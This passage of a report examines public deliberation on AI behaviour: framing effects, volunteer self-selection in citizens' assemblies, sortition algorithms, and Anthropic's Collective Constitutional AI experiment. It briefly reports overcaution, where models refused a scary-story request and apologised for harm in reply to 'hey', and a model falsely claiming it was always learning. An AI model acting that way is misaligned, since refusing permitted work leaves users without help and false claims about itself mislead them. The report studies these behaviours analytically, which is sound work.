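Baccaro and colleagues find the fall in support troubling partly because most political theorists favour rights for long-term residents. Agreement with theorists is a poor test for a convener, who would have to know the right answer before asking the panel. The group's apparent influence on its members is a better reason for concern.

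A panel that meets for four days might be less sensitive to its opening instruction than the Geneva students, who talked for 75 minutes without a briefing. The experiment is also not evidence against the confidential questionnaire that opens a deliberative poll, because all the students completed one and only some then had to announce a position to the group.

### Whether discussion weakens a framing

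Researchers disagree about how much discussion protects people against framing. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested this with articles about campaign finance reform in the United States. Some participants read about the reform's effect on free speech and others about the influence of special interests. Some participants discussed the issue in small groups before answering a survey. Discussion eliminated the articles' effect only when it brought together people who had read different framings.

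Hearing the other framing may reduce framing effects more than discussion does. Barisione cites research in which people became more tolerant when they saw an issue as a matter of free speech and more authoritarian when they saw it as a matter of public order. When both framings appeared together, their effects seemed to cancel out. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a handbook chapter, similarly argues that competition between political parties can provide much of the benefit attributed to deliberation.

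Even when discussion cancels out the difference between two framings, the resulting opinion can still depend on which framings were used. Suppose 45 per cent of people who read the free-speech article support reform, compared with 65 per cent of those who read the special-interest article, and both groups settle at 55 per cent after talking to one another. The gap has gone, but readers of an article about the cost to taxpayers might have settled at 40 per cent. If everyone had read the special-interest article, support could have stayed at 65 per cent however long they talked.

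People sometimes resist a framing that their whole group has received. Price and colleagues put 235 Americans from a national sample into 17 conservative, 15 liberal and 18 mixed online groups of about five people each. They asked some groups about "homosexual marriage" and "special rights", and others about "civil unions" and "equal rights". They expected the marriage wording to produce more opposition, but every effect they found depended on the group's politics. The marriage wording tended to drive liberal and conservative groups further apart. Groups also made more statements and expressed more ambivalence when given the wording their opponents preferred.

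Price and colleagues analysed what group members wrote to one another, which may not match how they would vote. If wording affected votes in the same way, the effect might not show in a panel's average. A wording that raised support by 8 points among liberals and lowered it by 8 among conservatives would leave the average of an evenly divided panel unchanged, but would add 2.4 points on a panel that was 65 per cent liberal.

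Barisione is more worried about framings that nobody recognises as partisan. At Tomorrow's Europe, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent, the largest shift among dozens of opinion questions. The briefing gave arguments for and against each approach to pensions in parallel columns. But it opened with a warning that an ageing population would have "serious implications for the economy", and its column of facts contained only population trends. Of the 18 arguments, only the last four concerned fairness, the strain of physical work or the risk of poverty. Members could therefore weigh both sides of each proposal while treating pensions mainly as a problem of cost.

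Barisione argues that this can happen even when the procedure has no formal flaw and the organisers do not intend it. Calvert and Warren (2014) make a related argument that framing settles what the problem is, which experts speak about it and which solutions are open for discussion. Adding more arguments about each solution does not reopen those decisions. Pellizzoni (2018), in *Framing (de)politicization in deliberative arenas*, goes further and criticises mainstream deliberative theory for overlooking how framing can depoliticise an issue.

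The pensions case does not show how much of the 24-point shift came from the framing. Barisione analysed the documents, not the conversations, and a roofer or a nurse in the room could have raised the strain of working to 67 without being prompted by the briefing. Participants may also have found the argument about ageing convincing on its merits. Barisione acknowledges that his method cannot measure the effect of a framing and that only an experiment designed to separate these explanations could do so.

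He proposes giving panels competing framings as well as competing arguments. Organisers would consult a wide range of people, identify the main ways they understand the issue, and involve advocates of each in writing the briefing. For the panel on medicines, one group might treat the issue as patient safety, another as an adult's right to decide, and a third as access to care for people who can't afford a doctor. Each group would put forward different facts and probably different rules. The convener still has to choose which framings to include, and each additional one will take up more of the panel's time.

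Druckman and Nelson's result suggests a simpler precaution when a panel could be asked either when a chatbot should refuse or when it should answer. Half the members at each table could receive one question and half the other, before they all discuss the same cases. This might reduce the effect of either wording, but it would not correct an assumption both questions share, such as that every user has a doctor to call.

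## Who agrees to take part, and can selection methods correct for it?

Most people decline an invitation to join a panel, and those who accept differ from those who don't. This self-selection bias skews the panel before any briefing or facilitation. For example, if a whole panel assumes that every user has a doctor to call, the person most likely to object is someone without one, who may have declined the invitation. Selection methods can correct for differences that organisers measure, but not for opinions that nobody recorded, and they can't add people who never volunteered.

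### How many people say yes

Most citizens' assemblies use some version of the two-stage civic lottery, in which organisers send letters to random households and then hold a second draw among the volunteers. Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, examined 29 European assemblies from 2020 and 2021 and found that nearly 80 per cent began this way, sending about 13,000 invitations on average. Besides age, gender and place of residence, their quotas often covered education, ethnicity or attitude to the assembly's subject. Among the exceptions, organisers in France dialled random phone numbers, and the Polish city of Łódź asked for volunteers.

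Typically, only 2 to 5 per cent of the people contacted agree to join, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median of 4 per cent among 343 cases in an OECD database, and nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent. Two Irish assemblies reached 7.5 and 10 per cent, and one in Georgia reached 44 per cent.

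Some of this variation comes from how organisers count. For Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110 people in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 households with an estimated 60,000 eligible residents, and 1,715 people volunteered. The response rate was 5.7 per cent if calculated per household and 2.9 per cent if calculated per eligible resident. Of the 5,000 people contacted for the 2017 assembly on Brexit, 55 per cent expressed interest in principle, but only 23 per cent agreed to enter the lottery when asked to commit.

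The rest of the variation reflects what people are asked to do. More people accept an invitation to a single weekend than to a series of weekends over several months. Spada and Peixoto also think people are more willing to come if they expect the panel to have some influence. The reasons for refusing that they cite from earlier research include scheduling conflicts, dislike of public meetings, a sense of being politically incompetent and doubt that the panel will change anything. A low acceptance rate would do no harm if such reasons were unrelated to people's views on the panel's question, but some probably are related.

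### Who stays away

The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, has compared its volunteers with the census. Gill and Lord's *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality* covers 344 people who volunteered for an assembly on UK democracy and 253 for one on the arts in Coventry. Each time, about 1.7 per cent of the invitation letters produced a volunteer. People with higher-education qualifications were about 2.2 times as common among the democracy volunteers as in the population, and about twice as common among the Coventry volunteers. The census was ten years old when the democracy assembly recruited, and education levels had risen since, so the true ratios are probably somewhat lower.

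People with few or no qualifications were underrepresented among volunteers. In the democracy pool, their share was 0.31 times their share of the population, and among non-white volunteers the ratio was 0.16. In Coventry it was about 0.4 regardless of ethnicity, although every black volunteer there had some qualifications. Both pools had too few non-white volunteers to show whether ethnicity makes this underrepresentation worse.

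The Foundation had sometimes used the deprivation of a volunteer's neighbourhood as a proxy for education, but Gill and Lord found that this does not work. After the Foundation sent extra letters to deprived areas, those areas supplied about the right share of volunteers, but more than half of these volunteers had higher-education qualifications, a proportion only slightly lower than in the pool as a whole. A quota on neighbourhood deprivation would therefore have barely reduced the education skew. Gill and Lord compare this proportion with a figure of around 5 per cent for the general population of deprived areas, but the contrast is less extreme than it appears, because the 5 per cent counts neighbourhoods that rank highly for education, not residents with qualifications.

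Organisers can fix this by setting a quota on education itself, as many do. Political attitudes are harder to correct for. In 2022 the government of Luxembourg convened a climate assembly with 60 members and 40 substitutes. *Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) compares the participants with the public.

| Characteristic | Assembly | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 53% | 53% |
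| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Put the environment before jobs and growth | 77% | At most 49% |

In a panel of about 60 members, chance could explain the gap in education but is very unlikely to explain the political gaps. Those gaps may be wider than they appear, because the figures for the public's political attitudes come from an online survey, which people uninterested in politics may also have skipped.

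Climate Assembly UK had an even more lopsided pool. The organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and only 4 of the 1,715 answered "not at all". A proportionate panel of 110 would have needed 6 or 7 such people, so even selecting all four would have left too few. These figures imply that roughly 1 in 900 people with this view volunteered, compared with 1 in 35 of everyone who was reached.

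An evaluation can miss a shortfall like this. Gąsiorowska rated all 21 assemblies for which she had the data as representative. But she counted an assembly as representative even if a group fell short because too few of its members had applied, which is the kind of shortfall self-selection produces.

### From an even split to 62.5 per cent

A modest difference in willingness to take part can change a panel's verdict. Suppose the public is evenly divided on whether the assistant should explain the risks of stopping a medicine and then help, and the convener invites 5,000 people from each side. If 5 per cent of supporters and 3 per cent of opponents accept, the pool contains 250 supporters and 150 opponents, so it is 62.5 per cent supporters. A panel of 100 drawn at random from that pool will have about 62 or 63 supporters, roughly the majority the imagined panel reported.

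The 12.5-point skew is two and a half times the 5-point standard error of a simple random sample of 100. A fair lottery would produce 63 or more supporters in fewer than one in a hundred such panels. Like any bias, the skew would be just as large on a bigger panel.

If *s* is the share of the public in favour and supporters are *ρ* times as likely to accept as opponents, their share of the pool is

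*ρs* / (*ρs* + 1 − *s*)

Acceptance rates affect the balance of opinion in the pool only through their ratio. If the population is evenly split, and 5 per cent of supporters and 3 per cent of opponents accept, 62.5 per cent of the pool will be in favour. Raising the rates tenfold, to 50 and 30 per cent, would leave that share unchanged, so the pool would not reflect the population any more accurately.

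High acceptance limits how skewed the pool can be. If a fraction *A* of all those invited accept, supporters can make up at most *s*/*A* of the pool. With an evenly split public and 4 per cent acceptance, the entire pool could be supporters. Redman, Spada and Peixoto, in *How representative is it really?*, mention a Japanese deliberative poll with an acceptance rate of 88 per cent. At that rate, supporters from the same evenly split public could make up at most 57 per cent of the pool, even if every one of them accepted.

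Quotas on age or region do not help if those traits are unrelated to opinion. Young and old volunteers are then both 62.5 per cent in favour, so changing the mix of ages has no effect. Even a quota on a closely related trait may do little. Suppose half the public are graduates, and 70 per cent of graduates are in favour, compared with 30 per cent of non-graduates. If supporters still accept at 5 per cent and opponents at 3 per cent, graduate volunteers will be 79.5 per cent in favour and other volunteers 41.7 per cent. A panel with equal numbers of each will be 60.6 per cent in favour. The education quota removes only about 2 points of the 12.5-point bias, because supporters within each group are still more likely to accept.

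The same quota would fully correct the skew if acceptance depended only on education. If 5 per cent of graduates and 3 per cent of non-graduates accepted, the pool would be 55 per cent in favour and the quota would bring it back to 50. An organiser who sees only the volunteers' ages, addresses and qualifications can't tell which of these situations applies.

Discussion may reduce the initial skew or increase it. If a quarter of the members on each side changed their minds, 62.5 per cent support would fall to 56.25 per cent, halving the error. But the error could grow if members tend to follow the majority at their table. Students in the Geneva experiment who did not begin by stating a position seemed to do this. Members also don't hear the arguments of people who stay away, so they may reach a different conclusion than they would have if those people had attended.

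### Giving reluctant groups a better chance

In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm to correct for self-selection, and tested it on the volunteers for Climate Assembly UK. The algorithm gives volunteers from groups that are less willing to take part a better chance in the second lottery, so that everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of a seat.

1. **Estimate each person's chance of volunteering.** Organisers know the traits of people who accepted but not of those who ignored the letter. The algorithm therefore compares the volunteers with an ordinary survey of the population, in this case 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, and also uses the overall acceptance rate of 2.9 per cent. It models a person's chance *q* as a baseline multiplied by one factor for each trait, such as education, age and region. Each factor is the chance that nothing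 connected with that trait stops the person from joining.
2. **Weight volunteers by the inverse of that chance.** For a panel of *k* people, volunteer *i* gets a selection probability of *k*(1/*qᵢ*) divided by the sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of volunteering is thus five times as likely to be picked as someone with a 5 per cent chance. The two steps cancel out, since the chance of volunteering is *q* and the chance of selection afterwards is proportional to 1/*q*.
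3. **Draw a panel that meets the quotas.** The algorithm turns these probabilities into a panel of exactly *k* people while keeping each group close to its expected number of seats. In the test, which used six traits, no group was ever more than four seats away.

The estimates suggested that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer for the climate assembly, with education having the strongest effect. The lowest estimated chance of volunteering for anyone in the pool was 0.78 per cent.

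In the example with 250 supporters and 150 opponents, this method would fully correct the imbalance on average if the organisers knew that 5 per cent of supporters and 3 per cent of opponents accept. The weights would be 20 for supporters and 33.3 for opponents. Each supporter would have a 20 per cent chance of selection and each opponent a 33.3 per cent chance, so the panel would have an average of 50 supporters and 50 opponents.

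But the algorithm assumes that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to volunteer. If nobody has recorded opinions about the chatbot, a supporter and an opponent of the same age, sex, region and education get the same weight, so any skew between supporters and opponents among the volunteers remains in the panel. The algorithm also assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering, and it needs enough volunteers from each group. Flanigan and colleagues left concern about climate change out of their main analysis because only four volunteers were unconcerned, and say that representing such groups proportionally would have required far more invitations.

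In their simulations, the correction worked when the estimates were right. In a synthetic population of 60 million, the algorithm gave people close to equal chances of reaching the panel, while the Sortition Foundation's algorithm at the time gave some people less than half their fair chance and others 1.3 times their fair chance. The simulation assumed the estimated chances of volunteering were correct, so it didn't test whether real people behave as the model predicts.

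*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, a widely adopted selection method with a more limited goal. LEXIMIN takes the pool of volunteers and the quotas as given, without estimating who was likely to volunteer. It makes the lowest selection probability of any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Older algorithms filled seats one at a time and could leave volunteers with unusual combinations of traits almost no chance of selection. In one pool of 1,727 people, where the average chance was 6.4 per cent, at least one person's chance was at most 0.03 per cent under the older algorithm. The minimum under LEXIMIN was 2.6 per cent. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

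LEXIMIN is fair to volunteers, but it does nothing for people who ignored the invitation letter. If the quotas cover only education, every graduate volunteer has the same chance of selection, so the excess of supporters among graduate volunteers carries over to the panel.

LEXIMIN also draws from a fairly small set of possible panels, which can leave it with none that meet a quota it wasn't told to enforce. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) tested this on data from 86 real lotteries. It removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and calculated how often each algorithm would still meet those quotas. For many categories, no panel in LEXIMIN's set did, so the probability was exactly zero.

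Their own algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. This is equivalent to drawing random panels from the pool until one meets the quotas, but much faster. It selected a panel in 78 of the 86 lotteries and was more likely to satisfy the missing quota. A version that kept LEXIMIN's selection probabilities but spread them over more panels also did better, so LEXIMIN's weakness comes from using a small set of panels, not from pursuing fairness.

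This helps with traits that the organisers forgot, as long as the pool contains a reasonable mix. It can't correct for a badly skewed pool, because a random draw from 250 supporters and 150 opponents will tend to pick more supporters, however many panels the algorithm considers.

Some volunteers also drop out on or around the first day. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing a panel that will still have the right size and mix after some members leave, instead of lining up substitutes. This protects the quotas against a second round of self-selection, though again only for recorded traits.

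Organisers could also set quotas for opinion. Climate Assembly UK balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change, and other assemblies have balanced members' attitudes to their subject. For the panel on medicines, organisers could ask volunteers how far a chatbot should press someone who plans to stop taking a drug. To set the quotas, they would need to survey the public on the same question, but some people would refuse that survey too, and many would have no settled answer. Volunteers might also change their answers if they guessed which opinion was in short supply.

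### Can such a panel claim to represent the public?

Spada and Peixoto, who promote and organise public participation, want panels to stop claiming to represent the population. Self-selection is only one of their reasons. The median panel in the OECD database had 40 members, so if 60 per cent of the public favoured a policy, chance alone could put a panel's initial support anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. Organisers' address lists also omit some people, such as the homeless. And because members influence one another, each panel counts as only one observation.

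They also argue that quotas can't make a small panel representative of combinations of traits. With five equal groups each for age, income, education and location, and two for gender, there are 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations. A panel would need at least that many members to include one person from each.

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, replied to an earlier version of this critique in the exchange with Spada and Peixoto. He argues convincingly that a random sample doesn't need a member from every combination of traits to estimate what the population thinks, which is why national surveys need only about a thousand people. But his argument relies on random sampling, and a lottery among volunteers is random only after most of the people invited have excluded themselves.

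Redman also points out that the panels he works on require at least 80 per cent support for a proposal, so a moderate error in composition should not reverse the result. The figures partly support him. If supporters are five-thirds as likely to accept as opponents, as in the example, a pool that is 80 per cent in favour comes from a public that is about 71 per cent in favour. Supporters would have to be four times as likely as opponents to accept for 80 per cent support on the panel to correspond to an evenly split public.

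Spada and Peixoto answer that a high threshold favours the status quo and can't make up for missing arguments. If the people who stayed away would have raised a point that changed everyone's mind, the panel may approve the wrong proposal almost unanimously. The bias towards the status quo is also a practical concern for an AI developer. The imagined panel's 62 to 38 vote would fail an 80 per cent threshold, but the chatbot still has to reply to the user, and it would probably default to whatever the developer had already chosen.

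Better pay might persuade more people who are reluctant to take part. Redman describes a proposal for an Australian assembly on housing that would pay members 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. He also thinks more people will accept as panels gain influence, and cites Irish acceptance rates above 10 per cent. Spada and Peixoto agree that pay and influence can matter but doubt they will solve the problem, and they note that nobody knows what new biases large payments would create. They also cite research showing that American juries still over-represent white, older and better-educated people, so even compulsory service may not be enough. Gill and Lord suggest knocking on doors in places where mailed invitations get few replies. Any of these methods would improve accuracy only by narrowing the gap between the two sides' willingness to join, and none of these sources measures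 that gap.

Redman claims only that panels are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". Spada and Peixoto would instead justify panels as a remedy for a known exclusion or as protection against organised groups. For example, a planning process in Vancouver had failed to attract renters, so a later assembly reserved places for them. Their example of organised groups is from an online forum where the Obama White House let the public submit and rank questions. After a campaign by an advocacy group, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana.

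That second justification suits AI developers well. A fan community or a campaign could easily flood an open online vote on a chatbot's behaviour, but it couldn't arrange for its members to receive letters from a random draw. Protection against capture is a weaker claim than representation, though, because it would let a developer say that no faction had chosen the rule, but not that an informed public would want it.

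Outsiders may or may not object when a panel differs from the public. In Luxembourg, Paulis and colleagues told randomly chosen survey respondents how the climate assembly's members compared with the public, and on average this barely changed their willingness to accept its recommendations. Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment by Germann in which even a small loss of representativeness significantly reduced a panel's legitimacy among citizens. Developers therefore can't rely on public complaints to reveal a skewed panel.

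### When the subject or the facilitator is AI

An invitation that mentions AI may put off people who distrust it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested part of this idea in a survey of 1,850 Germans. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or balancing participation. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to people and three to AI, and after each description asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

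Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, with a margin of error of 0.04. The average rating was 3.95 with a standard deviation of 1.98, so this "AI penalty" is about 15 per cent of a standard deviation. The effect was small on average, but it varied with how much people worried about AI's risks. The estimates imply a penalty of about 0.47 points for people one standard deviation more worried than average, and about 0.13 points for people one standard deviation less worried.

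Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report little or no penalty among people who saw large benefits and small risks in AI and tended to attribute human qualities to it. They estimate that none of these attitudes alone, at one standard deviation from the average, is enough to cancel the penalty, but that all three together more than cancel it. If stated interest translates into behaviour, a convener who advertises AI facilitation will therefore recruit a pool more favourable to AI than the public, and quotas on age or education won't reveal the difference.

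The experiment measured hypothetical interest, which may be a poor guide to actual participation. Income, education and having young children made no significant difference to stated interest, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that time and money matter more when people have to spend them. The respondents also came from an online survey panel, which probably included few people who avoid computers, so the penalty could be larger in the population as a whole.

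More importantly for developers, the experiment varied who ran the discussion but not the topic. The claim that a panel about AI would attract enthusiasts is an inference, and its best support comes from the climate assemblies. In both Luxembourg and Britain, people who cared about the subject were much more willing to take part. Similarly, people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to care how it answers medical questions than people who have never used one.

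Strong critics may care just as much, however. People unconcerned about climate change presumably stayed away from the climate assemblies because they saw no problem to discuss, whereas someone who thinks chatbots are dangerous has good reason to tell a developer so. A pool for an AI panel might then contain too many enthusiasts and critics and too few people without strong feelings. Its average view could be close to the public's even though its members were not typical, and the discussion would probably be more polarised. If the developer also used its own chatbot as the facilitator, some critics might decline to take part, which would raise the proportion of enthusiasts.

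### Lotteries and paid online panels

Developers can avoid posting thousands of letters by recruiting from a commercial online panel, a list of people who have signed up to answer surveys for payment. The firm can fill quotas for age, sex, region and education, as Ipsos did for the German experiment. In their own exercises, developers have sometimes added filters such as screening questions and language requirements.

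None of these sources compares the verdicts of a panel chosen by lottery and one recruited online on the same question. Spada and Peixoto warn that samples from crowdsourcing services or social media advertisements reflect digital divides and can leave out whole groups. Survey analysts can partly compensate by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups, though this corrects only for measured traits. Reweighting is harder to defend in a panel, where members expect each vote to count equally.

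Organisers who recruit by lottery also know whom they invited, so they can calculate an acceptance rate, compare volunteers with the population they came from, and follow up with a sample of those who declined. Nobody can calculate what share of the public has refused to join a commercial panel, because most people were never asked.

One advantage of online panels is that their members signed up before they knew the subject. Someone who joined three years ago to earn a little money did not join out of interest in AI. Suppose that supporters of the explain-then-help answer are slightly more comfortable online, and so 1.2 times as likely to belong to a panel and accept a task. An evenly split public would then yield a pool 54.5 per cent in favour, compared with 62.5 per cent from the lottery in the earlier example. The ratio of 1.2 is invented, but the example shows how a method that reaches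 fewer kinds of people could still produce a less skewed verdict on a particular question.

This advantage disappears if the firm names the subject in its invitation or if the task is long. Many people who will fill in a ten-minute survey would refuse four full days of discussion, and those who agree are volunteers, much like people who answer a letter. Quotas applied afterwards have the same limits. For example, the sortition panel that Sana and colleagues drew could include only people who had already chosen to rate chatbot answers.

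A convener could combine the strengths of both methods by writing to random addresses and offering good pay for several days of discussion on "a question about public life", without mentioning AI. People should learn the subject before they commit, and some will then withdraw. But the convener would already have their details and could ask for their opinions, which conveners never get from people who throw the letter away.

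## What did Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do with public input?

Anthropic and Meta have recruited members of the public through survey firms to say how AI should behave, and OpenAI has surveyed people in 19 countries. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles people voted for. OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after asking people to rank chatbot answers. Meta's deliberative polls, held with Stanford University, are the most similar to the panels in the experiments above, but Meta reports effects only on its products and policies.

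| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 in the United States | About 1,000 in 19 countries | 1,545 in four countries |
| Contact between them | Votes on one another's statements | None | Small-group video discussions |
| Briefing and experts | Instructions and a page of common questions | None reported | Vetted briefing and expert panels |
| What they produced | Statements about how AI should behave | Rankings of four answers, with reasons | Ratings of 38 proposals |
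| Reported use | Training an experimental model | Changes to the Model Spec | Product and policy decisions |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises did not select members by lottery, hold discussions or call witnesses. There were therefore no facilitators to bias the results, but recruitment, wording and staff decisions still could. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews early projects commissioned by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

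### Who wrote Anthropic's public constitution?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the responses into a constitution and trained a model on it. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used models far weaker than today's, but Huang and colleagues documented their decisions in unusual detail, so outsiders can see where staff influenced the result.

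The survey firm PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 people who roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. The team relied on the firm's demographic records and could not balance the sample by race. It also accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted off-topic or meaningless text.

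Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier test to pass than the filter, which required people to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it. Huang and colleagues don't report how many people failed. Those who did may include many who would first use a chatbot later, perhaps on a pharmacy's website, without having taken an interest in AI.

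Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. The team started with 21 "seed" statements to show what a useful statement looked like, and based seven of them on the constitution Anthropic staff had already written. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them and participants added many more.

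The published lists suggest a larger influence. The wording of at least nine seeds survives in the final 75 principles, sometimes merged with a similar statement, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One of the five is that the model should respect "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment ...". In Anthropic's announcement, Huang and colleagues cite this principle as an example of how the public list resembles the company's own, but the team had adapted it from the company's list. Participants voted for it, so it had public support, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the public and the company arrived at the same idea independently.

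People submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that a written principle could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Removing such requests makes sense for a list of training principles, but they still express views about how AI should behave, and a company could act on those views by other means.

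### A cut-off of 0.723

The team then had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. Polis sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the team scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus". With two groups, A and B, the score is

score = (share of A's voters who agree) × (share of B's voters who agree)

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other accepted a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 cut-off for inclusion in the constitution. If 70 people in the second group had voted on it, one more agreement, 57 instead of 56, would have been enough to include it.

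The numbers in the example are realistic. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) The surviving statements therefore received at most 139 votes each on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 voters in each group, the score in the example has a standard error of about 0.05, many times the 0.003 by which it missed the cutoff. The median score was 0.70, so many statements must have been close to the cutoff, and a different thousand people would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

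Anthropic based the cut-off on the length of its existing constitution. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. But if Anthropic's staff had written a shorter constitution, fewer public statements would have been accepted, and each would have needed more agreement.

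Multiplying the two shares protects small groups. Suppose 90 per cent of participants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and 95 per cent of group A but only 60 per cent of group B agree with a statement. Overall support is 91.5 per cent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the statement fails. Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing does, because the formula counts only agreement.

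A method this strict leaves out anything the public is divided on. In the imagined panel, the proposal to explain the risks of stopping a medicine and then help had 62 per cent support, so it could never pass. If the two groups were equal in size, its highest possible score would be 0.62 × 0.62, or 0.38. In the real exercise, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups didn't agree on them. Anthropic's announcement calls them conflicting public statements, but both were seed statements.

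Huang and colleagues are encouraged by how little the public disagreed, and suggest that participation might transcend partisan divides. But people may have agreed because they were voting on statements such as "AI should be respectful", which they could support without giving anything up. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, where public guidance would be most useful.

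Finally, staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Merging kept an idea from counting more than once when several people submitted it, but it also discarded evidence of how many people cared about it. The team debated this and was not sure it had made the right choice. In training, a principle that almost everyone supported had no more weight than one that had barely passed.

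### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own "Standard" constitution, keeping the other data and settings the same. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

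The Public and Standard models performed about equally well. On a test of general knowledge, the Public model scored 72.3 per cent and the Standard model 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively. Human raters found them about equally helpful.

The results for harm are harder to interpret. Based on raters' choices, the public model scored 0 and the Standard model 22, each with a margin of 8.9. This score is labelled "harmfulness" in the paper's table, which would make the Standard model slightly worse, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would make it slightly better. The text then concludes that people found the Standard model more *helpful*. The announcement reports no significant difference. The gap is small whichever label is right. On the usual version of this scale, 22 points means raters would choose one model over the other about 53 per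 cent of the time.

The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers tested this with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, which a biased model may answer with a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may have helped there. The results show that one list worked better than the other on this test, but not that consulting the public caused the improvement, since Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves. The researchers also report only one final model for each list, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

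Some sample replies show how a general principle can affect specific requests. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. People who supported that principle may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten its users, without wanting it to refuse requests for scary stories. Another public principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was always learning, although several other public principles call for truthfulness. The Standard model replied, more accurately, that it could not learn from new experiences.

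These are single replies to prompts the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often such differences occurred. The team also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

A user who plans to stop taking a medicine might also have received different advice from the two models. Anthropic's constitution included an instruction not to offer medical advice or give the impression of medical authority. The public list has no close equivalent, although one of the seed statements was that AI should not act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. Huang and colleagues published no comparison of the models on such questions.

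The team also made several technical decisions that shaped the models, all without public input. It trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologizing for earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the data on avoiding harm. Participants had not voted on how to balance caution against helpfulness, although that balance determined whether the model was usable.

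### Public input and Claude's current constitution

The models in this experiment were for research, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 does describe one addition from the research, a principle on respect for disability rights.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. The credits describe expert review and include no public vote, survey or panel.

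The 2023 method would also fit the new document poorly. Askell and colleagues generally prefer developing a model's judgement to giving it strict rules, and they explain the reasons for the rules they do include. A list of one-line statements with agreement scores contains no reasons. A panel that wanted to influence such a document would have to supply arguments and examples, which deliberation is better suited to producing than a Polis vote.

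Anthropic invited outsiders to criticise Claude's constitution after publishing it. In response, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommended in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Such criticism can improve a document, but it comes from people with the time and interest to read a long text about AI, a much narrower group than even the volunteers for a citizens' assembly.

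### OpenAI's survey of chatbot answers

In 2025 OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the best response was a matter of opinion. For each prompt they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. OpenAI generated three of the answers to reflect a range of views and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

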